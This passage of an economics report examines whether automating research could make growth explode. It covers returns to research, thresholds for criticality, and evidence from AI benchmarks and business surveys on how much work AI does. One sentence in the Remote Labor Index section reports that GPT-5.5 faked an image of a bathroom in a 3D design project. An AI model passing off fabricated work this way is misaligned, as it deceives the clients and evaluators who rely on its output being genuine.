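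The same formula gives a rough idea of how delays could affect a fully automated economy. The loop strengths calculated earlier for such an economy add up to about 7.5, and this sum plays much the same role as R. If every loop took five years, the effects of an improvement could grow by at most about 40% a year. If every loop took one year, the limit would be about 200%. The loops would actually differ in length, and nobody has measured them because no such economy exists yet, but the comparison suggests that construction times could matter as much as returns to research.

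Whether technological progress is accelerating depends on how one measures technology. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. Because an Elo rating is the logarithm of playing strength, strength has grown exponentially. The percentage growth rate has therefore fallen when measured in Elo but stayed constant when measured in playing strength. Burtsev chooses a single scale, measuring technology by how far the cost of a fixed set of research tasks falls.

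### Groups that are critical only together

Laboratories learn from one another, and industries use one another's products. Suppose each of two research groups has an R of 0.7 from its own work, and a 1% improvement in either eventually improves the other by 0.5%.

If the groups worked in isolation, a 1% improvement in one would lead to further gains of 0.7%, 0.49% and 0.34%, and the effect would die away. When they share their results, the first round improves the first group by 0.7% and the second by 0.5%, a total of 1.2%. Each group then benefits from both gains, so the total rises to 1.44% in the next round and 1.73% in the one after. The joint reproduction number is 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2, so the two groups together are above criticality, although neither is by itself. If secrecy reduced each group's effect on the other from 0.5 to 0.2, the joint number would fall to 0.9.

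With more groups or unequal links, Burtsev uses the spectral radius, as economists do for networks of technologies. An entire economy can therefore be critical when none of its industries is. Suppose an economy has ten industries, including mining, chipmaking and robotics. Each has an R of 0.3 from its own improvements, and a 1% improvement in any one of the other nine improves it by another 0.08%. The joint R is 0.3 + 9 × 0.08 = 1.02, but anyone who studied the industries separately would find each one far below criticality.

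Burtsev illustrates the effect of sharing with invented research networks. In one, three groups that are each below criticality alone share their results freely, and they take 2.8 years to get from AGI to artificial superintelligence, which in his model means a much higher level of ability. In another, three secretive laboratories take 6.1 years, although they put in 25% more effort, their loops are shorter and the leading laboratory is exactly at criticality alone. Burtsev chose the strength of each link to show the mechanism, so we can't infer from the comparison how much sharing would matter in practice.

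### When improvements run out

Physical and mathematical limits restrict how much any particular method can improve. An electric motor cannot turn more than 100% of its electricity into motion. Ord lists several possible limits for AI, including the best performance of silicon chips, the best performance of neural networks and the information in training data. An acceleration might therefore stop well short of the best possible AI system.

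As technology nears such a ceiling, the hardening in Burtsev's model becomes larger than the gain, and R falls below 1. The technological advances made during the acceleration remain.

He simulates this with a half-year delay. He places AGI halfway between today's technology and the ceiling, and superintelligence four fifths of the way. He assumes AGI would take 24 years to arrive without any feedback, which matches surveys of experts. The surviving fraction of the gain starts at one half and rises towards one as AI improves.

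| Gain (a) | Highest value of R | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Feedback speeds up progress even far below criticality. With a gain of 0.5, superintelligence arrives 22 years earlier than it would without feedback. With a gain of 3, R exceeds 1 only while technology is between about 11% and 30% of the way to the ceiling, and it never exceeds 1.06, but AGI still arrives in little more than half the time it would take without feedback. With a gain of 15, technology reaches both AGI and superintelligence within a single burst, and R falls below 1 when technology is about 87% of the way to the ceiling.

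Burtsev had no direct estimates of the gain, how much of it survives, or how steeply the hardening rises, so he picked values that produce clearly different paths. The years in the table therefore shouldn't be read as forecasts. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the feedback loop in AI research today is below the threshold, though they think it is getting stronger.

Scientific advances can also raise the ceiling. Suppose technology stands at 0.8 when the ceiling is 1, the surviving gain is 5 and R has fallen to 0.5. If an advance raises the ceiling to 2, the remaining distance grows from 0.2 to 1.2 and R jumps to 3. A machine economy that kept making such advances would alternate between accelerations and slower periods. Its long-run growth would depend on how often machines found new methods, a frequency that neither Burtsev nor Ord models.

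An economy with many technologies might follow a smoother path, because some would reach their ceilings while others were still far from theirs. As more technologies matured, each industry would have fewer improvements to pass on to the others. The joint reproduction number could then fall below 1 while several industries were still improving quickly.

### Coordination and construction

Burtsev notes that the limits on coordination described earlier could slow an acceleration before the delay does, even if loops are short and many improvements remain. Copies of one AI system also tend to share biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, but he expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

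In a note published by METR (2026), two members of Cunningham's team list reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out, including shortages of data, computing power and experiments. They don't find the evidence for any of these reasons overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Burtsev does model one shortage, of computers to run more capable AI systems. In his example, superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI, and the supply grows continuously at 25% a year. With a gain of 3, the software alone would take 11.8 years to get from AGI to superintelligence. If the economy has eight times the computing power AGI needs when the software reaches AGI, the supply is sufficient for superintelligence after about 10 years and causes no delay. If it has only twice what AGI needs, the supply takes almost 16 years to catch up. R can stay the same throughout,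 since better software may exist before anyone can run it at scale.

The 25% is a fixed assumption, like the growth rate of computing power in Restrepo's model. In a fully automated economy, it could rise as technology improved, and the speed of that rise would depend on how long the machines took to build the next factory.

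## What past research tells about diminishing returns

The 13% threshold and the sum of 7.5 under full automation both depend on estimates of r, the returns to research. These estimates are based on decades of research done by people, so they are a good guide to a machine economy only if economists measured the past correctly and machines would face similar diminishing returns.

### One growth rate divided by another

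The rule that r equals the growth rate of technology divided by that of research effort follows from Jones's equation. If research effort grows at rate g_L and technology at rate g_A, the growth rate of technology itself changes at the rate

λ × g_L − β × g_A

Adding researchers raises the growth rate of technology, while harder problems lower it. On a balanced path the two effects cancel, so g_A/g_L = λ/β = r.

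Dividing technology's growth rate by that of research effort gives the wrong value for r when technology's growth rate is changing. Suppose λ = 1 and β = 2, so that r is 0.5, and research effort grows by 10% a year. Technology will eventually grow by 5% a year. But in a young field with many easy discoveries left, it may still be growing by 12%, and the division gives 1.2. The field would seem to be above criticality, although its growth rate is falling and will drop to 10.6% within a year. When the growth rate is rising, the division gives too low a value.

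Cunningham and colleagues think that AI algorithms have improved steadily enough for the division to be a reasonable guide. They don't expect this to hold if AI starts to accelerate its own development.

Some researchers compare technology with all the research ever done in a field instead of the research done each year. If λ = 1, Jones's equation implies that each researcher-year raises A^β by the same amount. So once total research is large, each doubling of that total brings 1/β doublings of technology, and 1/β is again r.

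### Chips and the whole economy

Bloom, Jones and colleagues present the best-known data in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), which studies industries, products and individual firms. They treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, meaning growth per researcher. They count researchers by dividing research spending by researchers' wages. The number of researchers had risen and research productivity had fallen everywhere they looked.

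The main example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Sustaining that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. An 18-fold rise over about 40 years is growth of 7.2% a year, and doubling every two years is growth of 35% a year. Dividing the second rate by the first gives an r of about 5. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues get the same result for hardware from similar figures, 37% a year divided by 7.4%.

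Ideas for better chips have therefore become much harder to find, yet r is far above 1. Keeping the growth rate constant took 18 times as many researchers, but the number of transistors on a chip doubled 20 times, an increase of about a million times. If chips had done the research, that increase would have supplied far more labour than the harder problems required. So falling research productivity shows that β is above zero, but it doesn't show that r is below 1.

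Across the whole economy, research effort had to grow about three times as fast as technology, which gives the value of 0.32 used in the models. At that ratio, raising productivity by 1.3% a year takes about 4% more research each year. Trammell and Korinek's conclusion that automating research alone might not transform growth depends on this value.

Both values depend on which cases economists can measure. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light, but too many kinds of research had contributed to it, from electric generators to LEDs. They reported only cases where they could match an improvement to the research behind it.

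Estimates of r also depend on how technology is measured. Economists calculate an economy's productivity from output, capital and labour, so it rises when technology improves but also when people move to jobs that suit them better. Suppose research effort grew by 4% a year and productivity by 1.3%, but 0.3 percentage points of that came from better use of people's talents. Technology then grew by only 1% a year, so r is 0.25 instead of 0.32.

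### Software and chess engines

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues set the returns to software research at 1, a value that comes from chess engines, not AI models. Their calibration also has software research effort growing by 110% a year. They inferred that growth rate from the returns of 1 rather than observing it, so it can't independently support those returns.

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) studied Stockfish, a frequently updated open-source chess program. Between 2013 and 2024, each generation needed less computing power to play equally well. Progress was uneven, with a large jump in 2020 when the developers added a neural network. Erdil and colleagues estimate an r of about 0.83, slightly below the threshold for software research alone, and warn that dividing growth rates overstates the returns in this case.

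Chess engines may be a poor guide to AI, where more people work on a wider range of problems. *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models, using the number of published papers as a measure of research effort. The central estimates are all above 1, with the highest for language models. However, they are very uncertain, and Ho and Whitfill consider the data weak for all three fields.

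Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, measure returns by the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. They argue that the evidence makes an explosion plausible because AI software may be improving fast enough to outweigh diminishing returns. Their conclusion has many of the weaknesses that Ho and Whitfill describe because it depends on the same kind of data.

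### Inputs that nobody counted

Counts of papers or staff leave out much of the work behind an improvement. For example, most language models use residual connections, shortcuts that carry information past some layers of a network. Computer vision researchers invented them, so a count of papers about language leaves out that work. University research is also left out if only company employees are counted.

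Ho and Whitfill suspect that estimates of r for language models are too low because they leave out university research. University research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies, so including it would lower the measured growth rate of research effort and raise r. For example, if software efficiency and company research both triple each year, r is 1. If a broader measure of research only doubles each year, r is about 1.6.

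No rule determines how broadly to measure research effort. Erdil and colleagues point out that someone studying chess engines could count only the people working on the leading programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a new field, the narrow count often grows much faster because it starts from almost nothing.

The data rarely show which measure of research effort is right. Erdil and colleagues often found that no measure explained progress significantly better than assuming that research effort has no effect. That assumption is absurd, but research effort and progress both rise smoothly over time, so many possible relationships between them fit the data.

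Computing power is the most important input left out of estimates for AI research, because it grew even faster than the number of researchers. Ho and Whitfill estimate its effect from OpenAI's growth since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They estimate that, at continuously compounded rates, staff grew 85% a year, computing power 130% and software efficiency 110%. With staff as the only input, r would be 110/85, or about 1.3.

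Ho and Whitfill combine the inputs by weighting each one by its share of research spending. If a company divides its budget well, the last dollar spent on computers adds as much research as the last dollar spent on staff, and each input's share of spending equals its elasticity. They estimate that computing accounts for about two thirds of spending, which implies that research effort grew by 115% a year and that r is about 0.96.

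This value still assumes that staff and computing power both grow. If AI systems supply unlimited labour but the stock of computers stays fixed, only labour's share of research effort, one third, can grow. The effective returns are then 0.96/3, or 0.32, well below the threshold for an explosion in software alone. They are about 0.40 if computing's share is 59%, the low end of Ho and Whitfill's range, and about 0.23 if it is 75%, the high end. These figures assume an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and computing power, which Whitfill and Wu could neither confirm nor rule out with their data.

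For chips, leaving out computing power matters less, because progress in chips provides more of it. Suppose chip companies spend a fifth of their research budgets on computers. If their budgets grow by 7.4% a year and each dollar buys 37% more computing, their computing power grows by 44.4% a year. Total research effort then grows by 14.8% a year, and r is 2.5 instead of 5. But better chips then speed up chip research even without AI, through a feedback loop with a strength of 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5. To cause an explosion, machines would have to do 25% of the tasks humans do in chip research, instead of 20%.

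Even with perfect data, predicting the effects of automation would mean using r far outside the range in which economists measured it. Jones wrote his equation for an economy whose productivity and number of researchers grow by a few per cent a year. Chip research took about four decades to grow 18-fold. Automation could multiply research labour by much more than that within a few years, and no data show whether r would stay the same.

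Ho and Whitfill therefore want researchers to run experiments. In one, researchers could train models with old and new algorithms on the same data to find out how much past progress came from better data. In another, they could test whether algorithms that work well in small training runs also work in large ones. If they do, AI researchers could make discoveries with few computers. The second experiment is expensive because it eventually requires a training run as large as those of the leading companies. Ho and Whitfill doubt that experiments alone will settle the question.

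### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran experiments of this kind with small language models. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, so that training a model to the same level took 1/22,000 of the computing power. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions had produced this gain.

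One study changed one part of a small model at a time and measured how much computing power the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most changes saved less than half of the computing power. Together, the tested improvements made training 7.9 times as efficient, whereas multiplying their separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times. Including other research on inventions it did not test, the study estimates a total gain of less than 100-fold for small models.

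The proposed explanation is that some inventions save much more computing power in large training runs than in small ones. The researchers compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extending the trend to the largest training runs of 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

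The Transformer's advantage therefore grows about tenfold from the smallest of these scales to the largest, without any new invention. Someone who measured only the efficiency of the leading models would count this growth as algorithmic progress, even though it came from building more computers.

A second invention, Chinchilla scaling, also matters more at large scale. Developers used to make their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on, until researchers at DeepMind showed in 2022 how to balance the two. Extrapolating to the computing power of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues account for a total gain of 3,360-fold. The switch to Transformers contributes a factor of 352 and Chinchilla scaling a factor of 3.7. Together, they make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts equally.

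These figures are much less certain than the experimental results. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, the numbers that a model learns, while leading models in 2023 had many billions. Extrapolating that far would turn a small error in the trend into a large one. Gundlach and colleagues also had to make assumptions about how developers had balanced model size and data in the past.

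If they are right, r could overstate what AI researchers would achieve with a fixed number of computers. In Ord's equation for software, doubling efficiency always has the same effect as doubling the number of computers. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which this is false. AI capability equals T × A, where T is the computing power for training and A is algorithmic efficiency, but only until A reaches T. With T fixed at 1,000, capability can rise to 1 million, after which better algorithms would add nothing until someone built more computers.

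Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates of algorithmic progress. If research effort in AI has roughly tripled each year, as they assume, these estimates imply the following returns.

| Kind of algorithmic progress | Efficiency gain per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Early training, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.37 |
| Early training, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.83 |
| Early training, an average over many models | 3-fold | 1.0 |
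| All stages of development, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All stages of development, higher estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

A company that stopped buying computers would still have very many of them, so the value for small models is probably too pessimistic. The value for the largest models may be too optimistic, because the computing power those models used grew about fourfold each year. Without that growth, inventions such as the Transformer would not have kept becoming more useful. AI researchers might concentrate on inventions that work at a fixed scale, but nobody knows how many of those are left to find.

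Josephson's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities?* reports University of Chicago research suggesting that the algorithms that help large models most also take the most computing power to find and test. A laboratory with a fixed number of computers could then struggle both to find these algorithms and to benefit from them.

### The thresholds with lower returns

If the returns in software and hardware are lower than Davidson, Halperin and colleagues assume, partial automation is much less likely to cause an explosion. The table applies their condition to several combinations, keeping the returns to research in the rest of the economy at 0.32.

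| Returns in hardware | Returns in software | Automation needed in every sector | Automation needed in hardware research alone | Sum under full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 13% | 20% | 7.5 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 15% | 20% | 6.9 |
| 2.5 | 0.32 | 23% | 40% | 4.4 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 35% | about 100% | 2.9 |
| 0.32 | 0.32 | 46% | impossible | 2.2 |

Lower returns in software hardly change the threshold for equal automation, because hardware has such a large weight. They matter much more if software research is the only field that machines take over completely. With software returns of 0.32 instead of 1, machines would also have to do about 10% of the tasks in every other sector, or 27% if the returns in hardware are only 1. These figures are somewhat pessimistic, because the condition leaves out the extra computing power that better and cheaper chips would provide for software experiments.

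The value of r for hardware could be near 1. Thompson and colleagues cited microprocessor prices that fell by 48% a year from 1994 to 2004 and by 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. If research effort grew by 7.4% a year throughout, these declines imply an r of almost 9 for the earlier period and about 1.1 for the later one. Progress was far from steady, so neither number is a reliable estimate of r, but the difference shows how much the choice of period matters.

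Errors in the historical estimates could therefore move the threshold for equal automation from an eighth of all tasks to nearly half, but the sum under full automation stays above 1 in every row. That result holds only if resources are plentiful and returns stay roughly constant at levels of technology far beyond today's.

### When more people meant faster growth

Human history contains one long period in which higher output led to more researchers. In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Michael Kremer (1993) modelled this period by assuming that better technology feeds more people instead of making them richer, and that a larger population has more new ideas. Population should then grow faster the larger it is. Kremer found this pattern in estimates of world population from a million years ago until birth rates fell in the twentieth century.

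The doubling times of 1,100 and 40 years that Davidson and colleagues cite fit the pattern. They correspond to growth of about 0.06% and 1.7% a year, so a population 16 times as large grew about 27 times as fast.

This acceleration happened even though the amount of land was fixed. Suppose land accounts for a third of production. Technology that is 1% better can then support 3% more people at the same income, and these people eventually improve technology by a further 3r%. Growth therefore accelerates if r is above a third. A fully automated economy with a fixed amount of land faces the same condition, with machines in place of people.

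Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age. Around 1500, the connected land mass of Europe, Asia and Africa had the most people and the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, followed by Australia and then Tasmania. The population of tiny Flinders Island had died out. The ranking matches the theory, but it includes only five regions, and larger land masses also have more plants and animals that people can domesticate.

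Later studies disagree about how smooth the acceleration was. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, David Roodman (2020) fits a model with random shocks to estimates of world output over the past 12,000 years. Growth in the model accelerates until output becomes infinite, most likely around the middle of this century, although the world economy has recently grown more slowly than the model predicts. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel (2020) objects that population figures for the distant past are partly guesswork. He thinks the data are equally consistent with long periods of steady growth and a few separate jumps, such as the Industrial Revolution.

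The feedback weakened when people in richer countries began to have fewer children. World population grew by about 2% a year in the late 1960s and now grows by less than 1%. Research effort kept rising because a larger share of people became researchers, but that share can't rise forever. Economic growth in rich countries stopped accelerating, as Jones's model predicts.

This history makes it more plausible that growth would accelerate again if machines restored the feedback that population growth once provided. It is weaker evidence about how far the acceleration would go. World output grew by only about 5% a year at its fastest, in the decades after the Second World War. Each round of the feedback also took a human generation, and people learned from their parents and neighbours. No historical data show how r behaves when the researchers are copies of the same software and their number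 doubles every year.

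## How much of the economy's work AI can do so far

The thresholds for explosive growth depend on returns to research and on f, the cost-weighted share of people's current tasks that machines take over. AI systems have recently become much better at office and remote work, but high test scores do not mean that f is high.

### Four measures of automation

Suppose an accounting firm spends its wages on four tasks and then starts to use AI.

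| Task | Share of wages | What AI does | Contribution to f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering invoices | 20% | Nine tenths of the invoices | 18% |
| Writing reports | 30% | Every draft, but checking it takes a third of the old writing time | 20% |
| Advising clients | 30% | Nothing | 0% |
| Counting stock in warehouses | 20% | Nothing | 0% |

The firm's f is 38%, provided the AI system costs less than the staff time it saves. If correcting the reports took people as long as writing them once did, f would be only 18%. A business survey would count the firm as an AI user in both cases. If graders accepted 95 of 100 reports from the same system, its test score would be 95%.

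Discussions of automation often confuse four measures:

- success on test tasks, or how often AI's work meets a set standard
- use by firms, or how many firms have AI in some part of their business
- tasks done without people, from start to finish
- tasks done more cheaply than by people, including the cost of checking and of failed attempts

In the models, firms automate a task when machines can do it alone and at lower cost. Test scores and counts of AI users therefore do not measure f.

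### Office and remote work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests AI models on office tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. The best models in 2025 produced work close in quality to that of these experts. However, the savings in time and money analysed in the paper assume that a person oversees the model.

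Newer scores are harder to interpret. Vellum, a software company, gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 1,853 and Claude Opus 5 1,824 on a version called GDPval-AA v2. These scores rank the models but don't show what share of their work a professional would accept.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures the share of a set of freelance projects that AI agents can complete. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the set consists of 240 projects from 358 freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. Half of the projects took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200. The projects include a new design for an engagement ring and a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. An AI agent counts as completing a project if evaluators think a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the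 freelancer's.

When the Center for AI Safety and Scale's test came out in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8%. *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (Welingelichte Kringen, 2026) reports that on 10 November Claude Fable 5.2 led with 41.3%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 21.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 20.8%. The Center for AI Safety says the score doubles every three months. That pace has to slow, because the score would otherwise pass 100% within four months.

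The underlying abilities may be improving more smoothly than these jumps suggest. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. It found broad, continuous improvement and little sign of sudden jumps in narrow groups of tasks. The Remote Labor Index gives no credit for work that is almost good enough, so a modest gain in quality can make many projects acceptable at once.

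AI does best at making sound effects and logos, writing reports, and finding and sorting data. It has the most trouble with projects in which many files must match, such as a 3D model of a house that has to look right from every side. It also often fails at programming projects.

Checking the work is difficult too. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an AI judge that the researchers adjusted until it matched human verdicts on earlier models. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas people accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D model and look at its shape. As long as people have to do such checks, part of each project remains human work.

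The test leaves out physical work, direct contact with clients and projects whose results take a long time to judge. Brand and Burnham (2026) also argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are too well defined and self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could do whole jobs. For example, a freelancer designing a bathroom may first spend a week finding out what the client wants.

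In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in his newsletter One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick describes asking the AI model Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn him at least $20,000 in a year. The model screened 22 ideas, chose a service that tells equipment sellers about planned park and water projects, and read public agendas from 201 local governments to write the first issues. It is too early to tell whether the business works because customers have not had time to buy. Mollick calls the model "almost" a general intelligence for work on a computer, but notes that most jobs also include a lot of other work.

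### When an AI attempt saves money

The test results also help to show when AI is cheaper. Suppose a client lets an AI agent try first and hires a freelancer only if the result is unusable. If the freelancer charges H, the AI attempt and the check together cost c, and the chance of success is p, the expected cost is

c + (1 − p) × H

This is less than the price H only if c, the cost of the attempt and the check, is below p × H, where p is the success rate. At a success rate of 41.3% and the median price of $200, that limit is $83. At the 15.8% that Fable 5 achieved in July, it would have been $32.

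In July, the Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project and the other models up to $50. The researchers chose limits that most projects would not reach, so actual spending was often lower. If Fable 5.2 spent the full $150, trying it first would lose money on a $200 project. At the same success rate, it would save money on a project at the average price of $633, where the break-even cost of an attempt is $261. A client who knew in advance which projects AI could do would save more by giving it only those.

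Scale Labs also publishes a measure of cost savings, which counts a failed attempt as saving nothing. This overstates the savings, because the client has paid for the failed attempt and still needs a freelancer.

### Long software tasks

METR tests AI models on tasks that mostly involve software. It records how long skilled people take for each task, then fits a curve to a model's successes and failures to estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. This length, called the model's time horizon, was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

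*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it fails half the time, and to find it, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. Two models with true horizons of 20 and 200 hours might therefore look much the same.

An AI model with a 16-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a programmer 16 hours, so the horizon does not show that AI can replace a programmer for two days at a time. If a project consisted of five such tasks in a row and nobody corrected the failures, the model would complete all five only about 3% of the time, assuming that its failures were independent. Economic models of automation apply only if machines finish the work reliably or their failures cost little to find and repair.

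The method also assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. This holds for research tasks at OpenAI, whose *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents complete 46% of tasks that take people two to four hours, but 35% of those that take four to eight. But on the Remote Labor Index, AI's success rate does not fall as tasks take people longer. AI can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, yet it fails to transcribe music that a professional could write down quickly. Time horizons for software are therefore weak evidence of how soon AI will do other remote work.

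### Physical work

When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it made several claims about what the model could do in the physical world. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company's account of robots that solved a puzzle cube, unscrewed a bottle cap and drew a picture under the model's control. On RoboDojo, a test in which AI steers a simulated two-armed robot using camera images, the model did better than other general models and most systems built specifically for robots.

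These results are surprising for a model that wasn't explicitly trained on some of the tasks. But companies choose which demonstrations to show, and simulated robots don't wear out or injure real patients. Neither result shows how many hours a robot could work in a kitchen or on a building site before a person had to intervene.

AI is further along in designing products than in building them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that one of the company's models designed three working electronic devices from scratch. Libnanews' *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes them as a USB speaker, a voice assistant and a portable virtual pet. Engineers at a partner company built and tested them because the model had no connection to instruments or manufacturing machines. The devices reportedly worked without electrical changes, but nobody has fully tested their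 circuits, measured how hot they get or certified them for sale.

Machines have done some physical work without people for years. Robots weld car bodies, driverless trucks haul ore at some mines, driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, and laboratory robots move liquids between tubes. Most of these machines do a narrow set of tasks in places that people have mapped or arranged for them, and people still maintain them. Companies are testing humanoid robots in factories and warehouses, where a general-purpose machine could take over more varied tasks.

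The welding robots do not raise f, because they are ordinary capital in the growth models, like lathes. Automating the work of a taxi company's remaining drivers or a mine's repair crew would raise f.

### What firms and workers report

In the US Census Bureau's regular survey of a representative sample of businesses, 17% to 20% used AI between December 2025 and May 2026 (*Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). These figures are not comparable with earlier ones. The Bureau used to ask only about AI used in producing goods or services, but since November 2025 it has asked about AI used in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026), so a furniture maker that uses a chatbot only to write advertisements now counts as a user.

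AI use is more common in large firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) finds that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Among very large firms in finance, information and professional services, the share was 50% to 60%. But 57% of all firms that used AI did so in only three or fewer business functions.

Other surveys give much higher figures because they cover different people and use different questions. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a survey in which about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work. *Firm Data on AI*, which draws on surveys of executives, reports that 69% of firms use AI. The same executives average only 1.5 hours of AI use a week, less than 4% of a 40-hour week, and a person is present during those hours.

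In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues also asked executives about AI's effects. Nine in ten reported that AI had not changed employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. Over the next three, the executives expect it to raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%, so each unit of output would need about 1.5% less labour. Even if all of this came from machines taking over tasks, f would rise by only about 1.5 percentage points.

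These answers may already be out of date. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, a summary of the study, dates the responses to between November 2025 and January 2026. At that time, the best agents completed less than 5% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index. Firms also need time to reorganise work around a new tool. The survey is therefore good evidence that f had barely risen by early 2026, but weak evidence about what models released since then will do.

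Interviews suggest that firms are replacing people with AI gradually. Anthropic's economists interviewed staff at 58 American companies, all of them Anthropic's customers, so the sample is not representative. Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026) reports that only two of the companies had abolished a job and dismissed someone because of automation. Two thirds were hiring fewer people than they would have without AI, and nine had cut back on contractors. Contractors often do work that is easy to describe and hand over, such as reviewing a contract or answering a customer's question, and such work is also easier to give to AI.

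Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, find that routine clerical roles are declining and relative demand for skilled technical roles is growing. They find little sign that total employment will soon fall.

Freelance markets show the effects of AI earlier than most because clients can change whom they hire with each project. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand fell by about 7% in the kinds of work most exposed to AI, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). But some of the work AI takes over comes back to freelancers, and in PYMNTS's *The Wage to Wallet™ Index*, 36.6% of digital freelancers said clients had asked them to fix or finish something AI had produced.

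AI creates new tasks for people too. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. AI companies can sort people's conversations with their models by occupation. These data show which occupations use AI, but not whether a lawyer who asked for a draft contract used it, rewrote it or threw it away.

### Where the evidence is strong and where it is missing

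| Kind of work | Evidence from tests | Evidence from practice |
|---|---|---|
| Logos, sound effects, reports, finding data | Strong: among the projects AI completes most often | Some: lower demand for exposed freelance work |
| Software with a clear goal | Strong: tasks of many hours, half the time | Some: companies have cut contractors, including developers |
| Routine clerical work | Some: tests of text-based tasks | Some: executives report fewer such roles |
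| Designs with many matching files | Some, but AI often fails | Little |
| Handling objects | Little: demonstrations and a simulation | Established robots, mostly in arranged settings |
| Mining | None | Driverless trucks at some mines, but no measured share of all tasks |
| Construction, maintenance, care | None | No measured share of all tasks |

The tests leave out the work in the last two rows by design, because the test tasks consist of text, software or other files on a computer. Their results therefore don't show whether machines can do this work or how close they are to doing it. An AI system that can explain how to repair a pump may still be unable to reach a rusted bolt behind it.

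Some of these gaps matter more for growth than others. A machine economy could expand while people still cared for the sick, but it could not expand without mining, construction and repairs.

### How to measure f

A test score may be a poor guide to f. Jones and Tonetti put cognitive work at a third of output. If a score of 41.3% meant that AI could do 41.3% of that work, f would be about 14% for the whole economy, just above the 13% threshold for explosive growth. The executives' forecasts imply a figure about a tenth as large.

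The larger figure is wrong for several reasons. The Remote Labor Index covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, and freelance projects are not a random sample of cognitive work. Each project counts equally in the score, whether it cost $50 or $5,000. Success on a test also does not mean a firm has handed the work to AI. The 13% threshold assumes equal automation in every sector. If machines took over 14% of tasks in the production of goods and services and none in research, the loop strengths would add up to only 0.14.

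A statistical office could measure f directly, with a separate value for each sector:

1. Draw a random sample of paid working hours, including hours in mines, hospitals and chip laboratories, and divide them into tasks. Weight each task by its cost.
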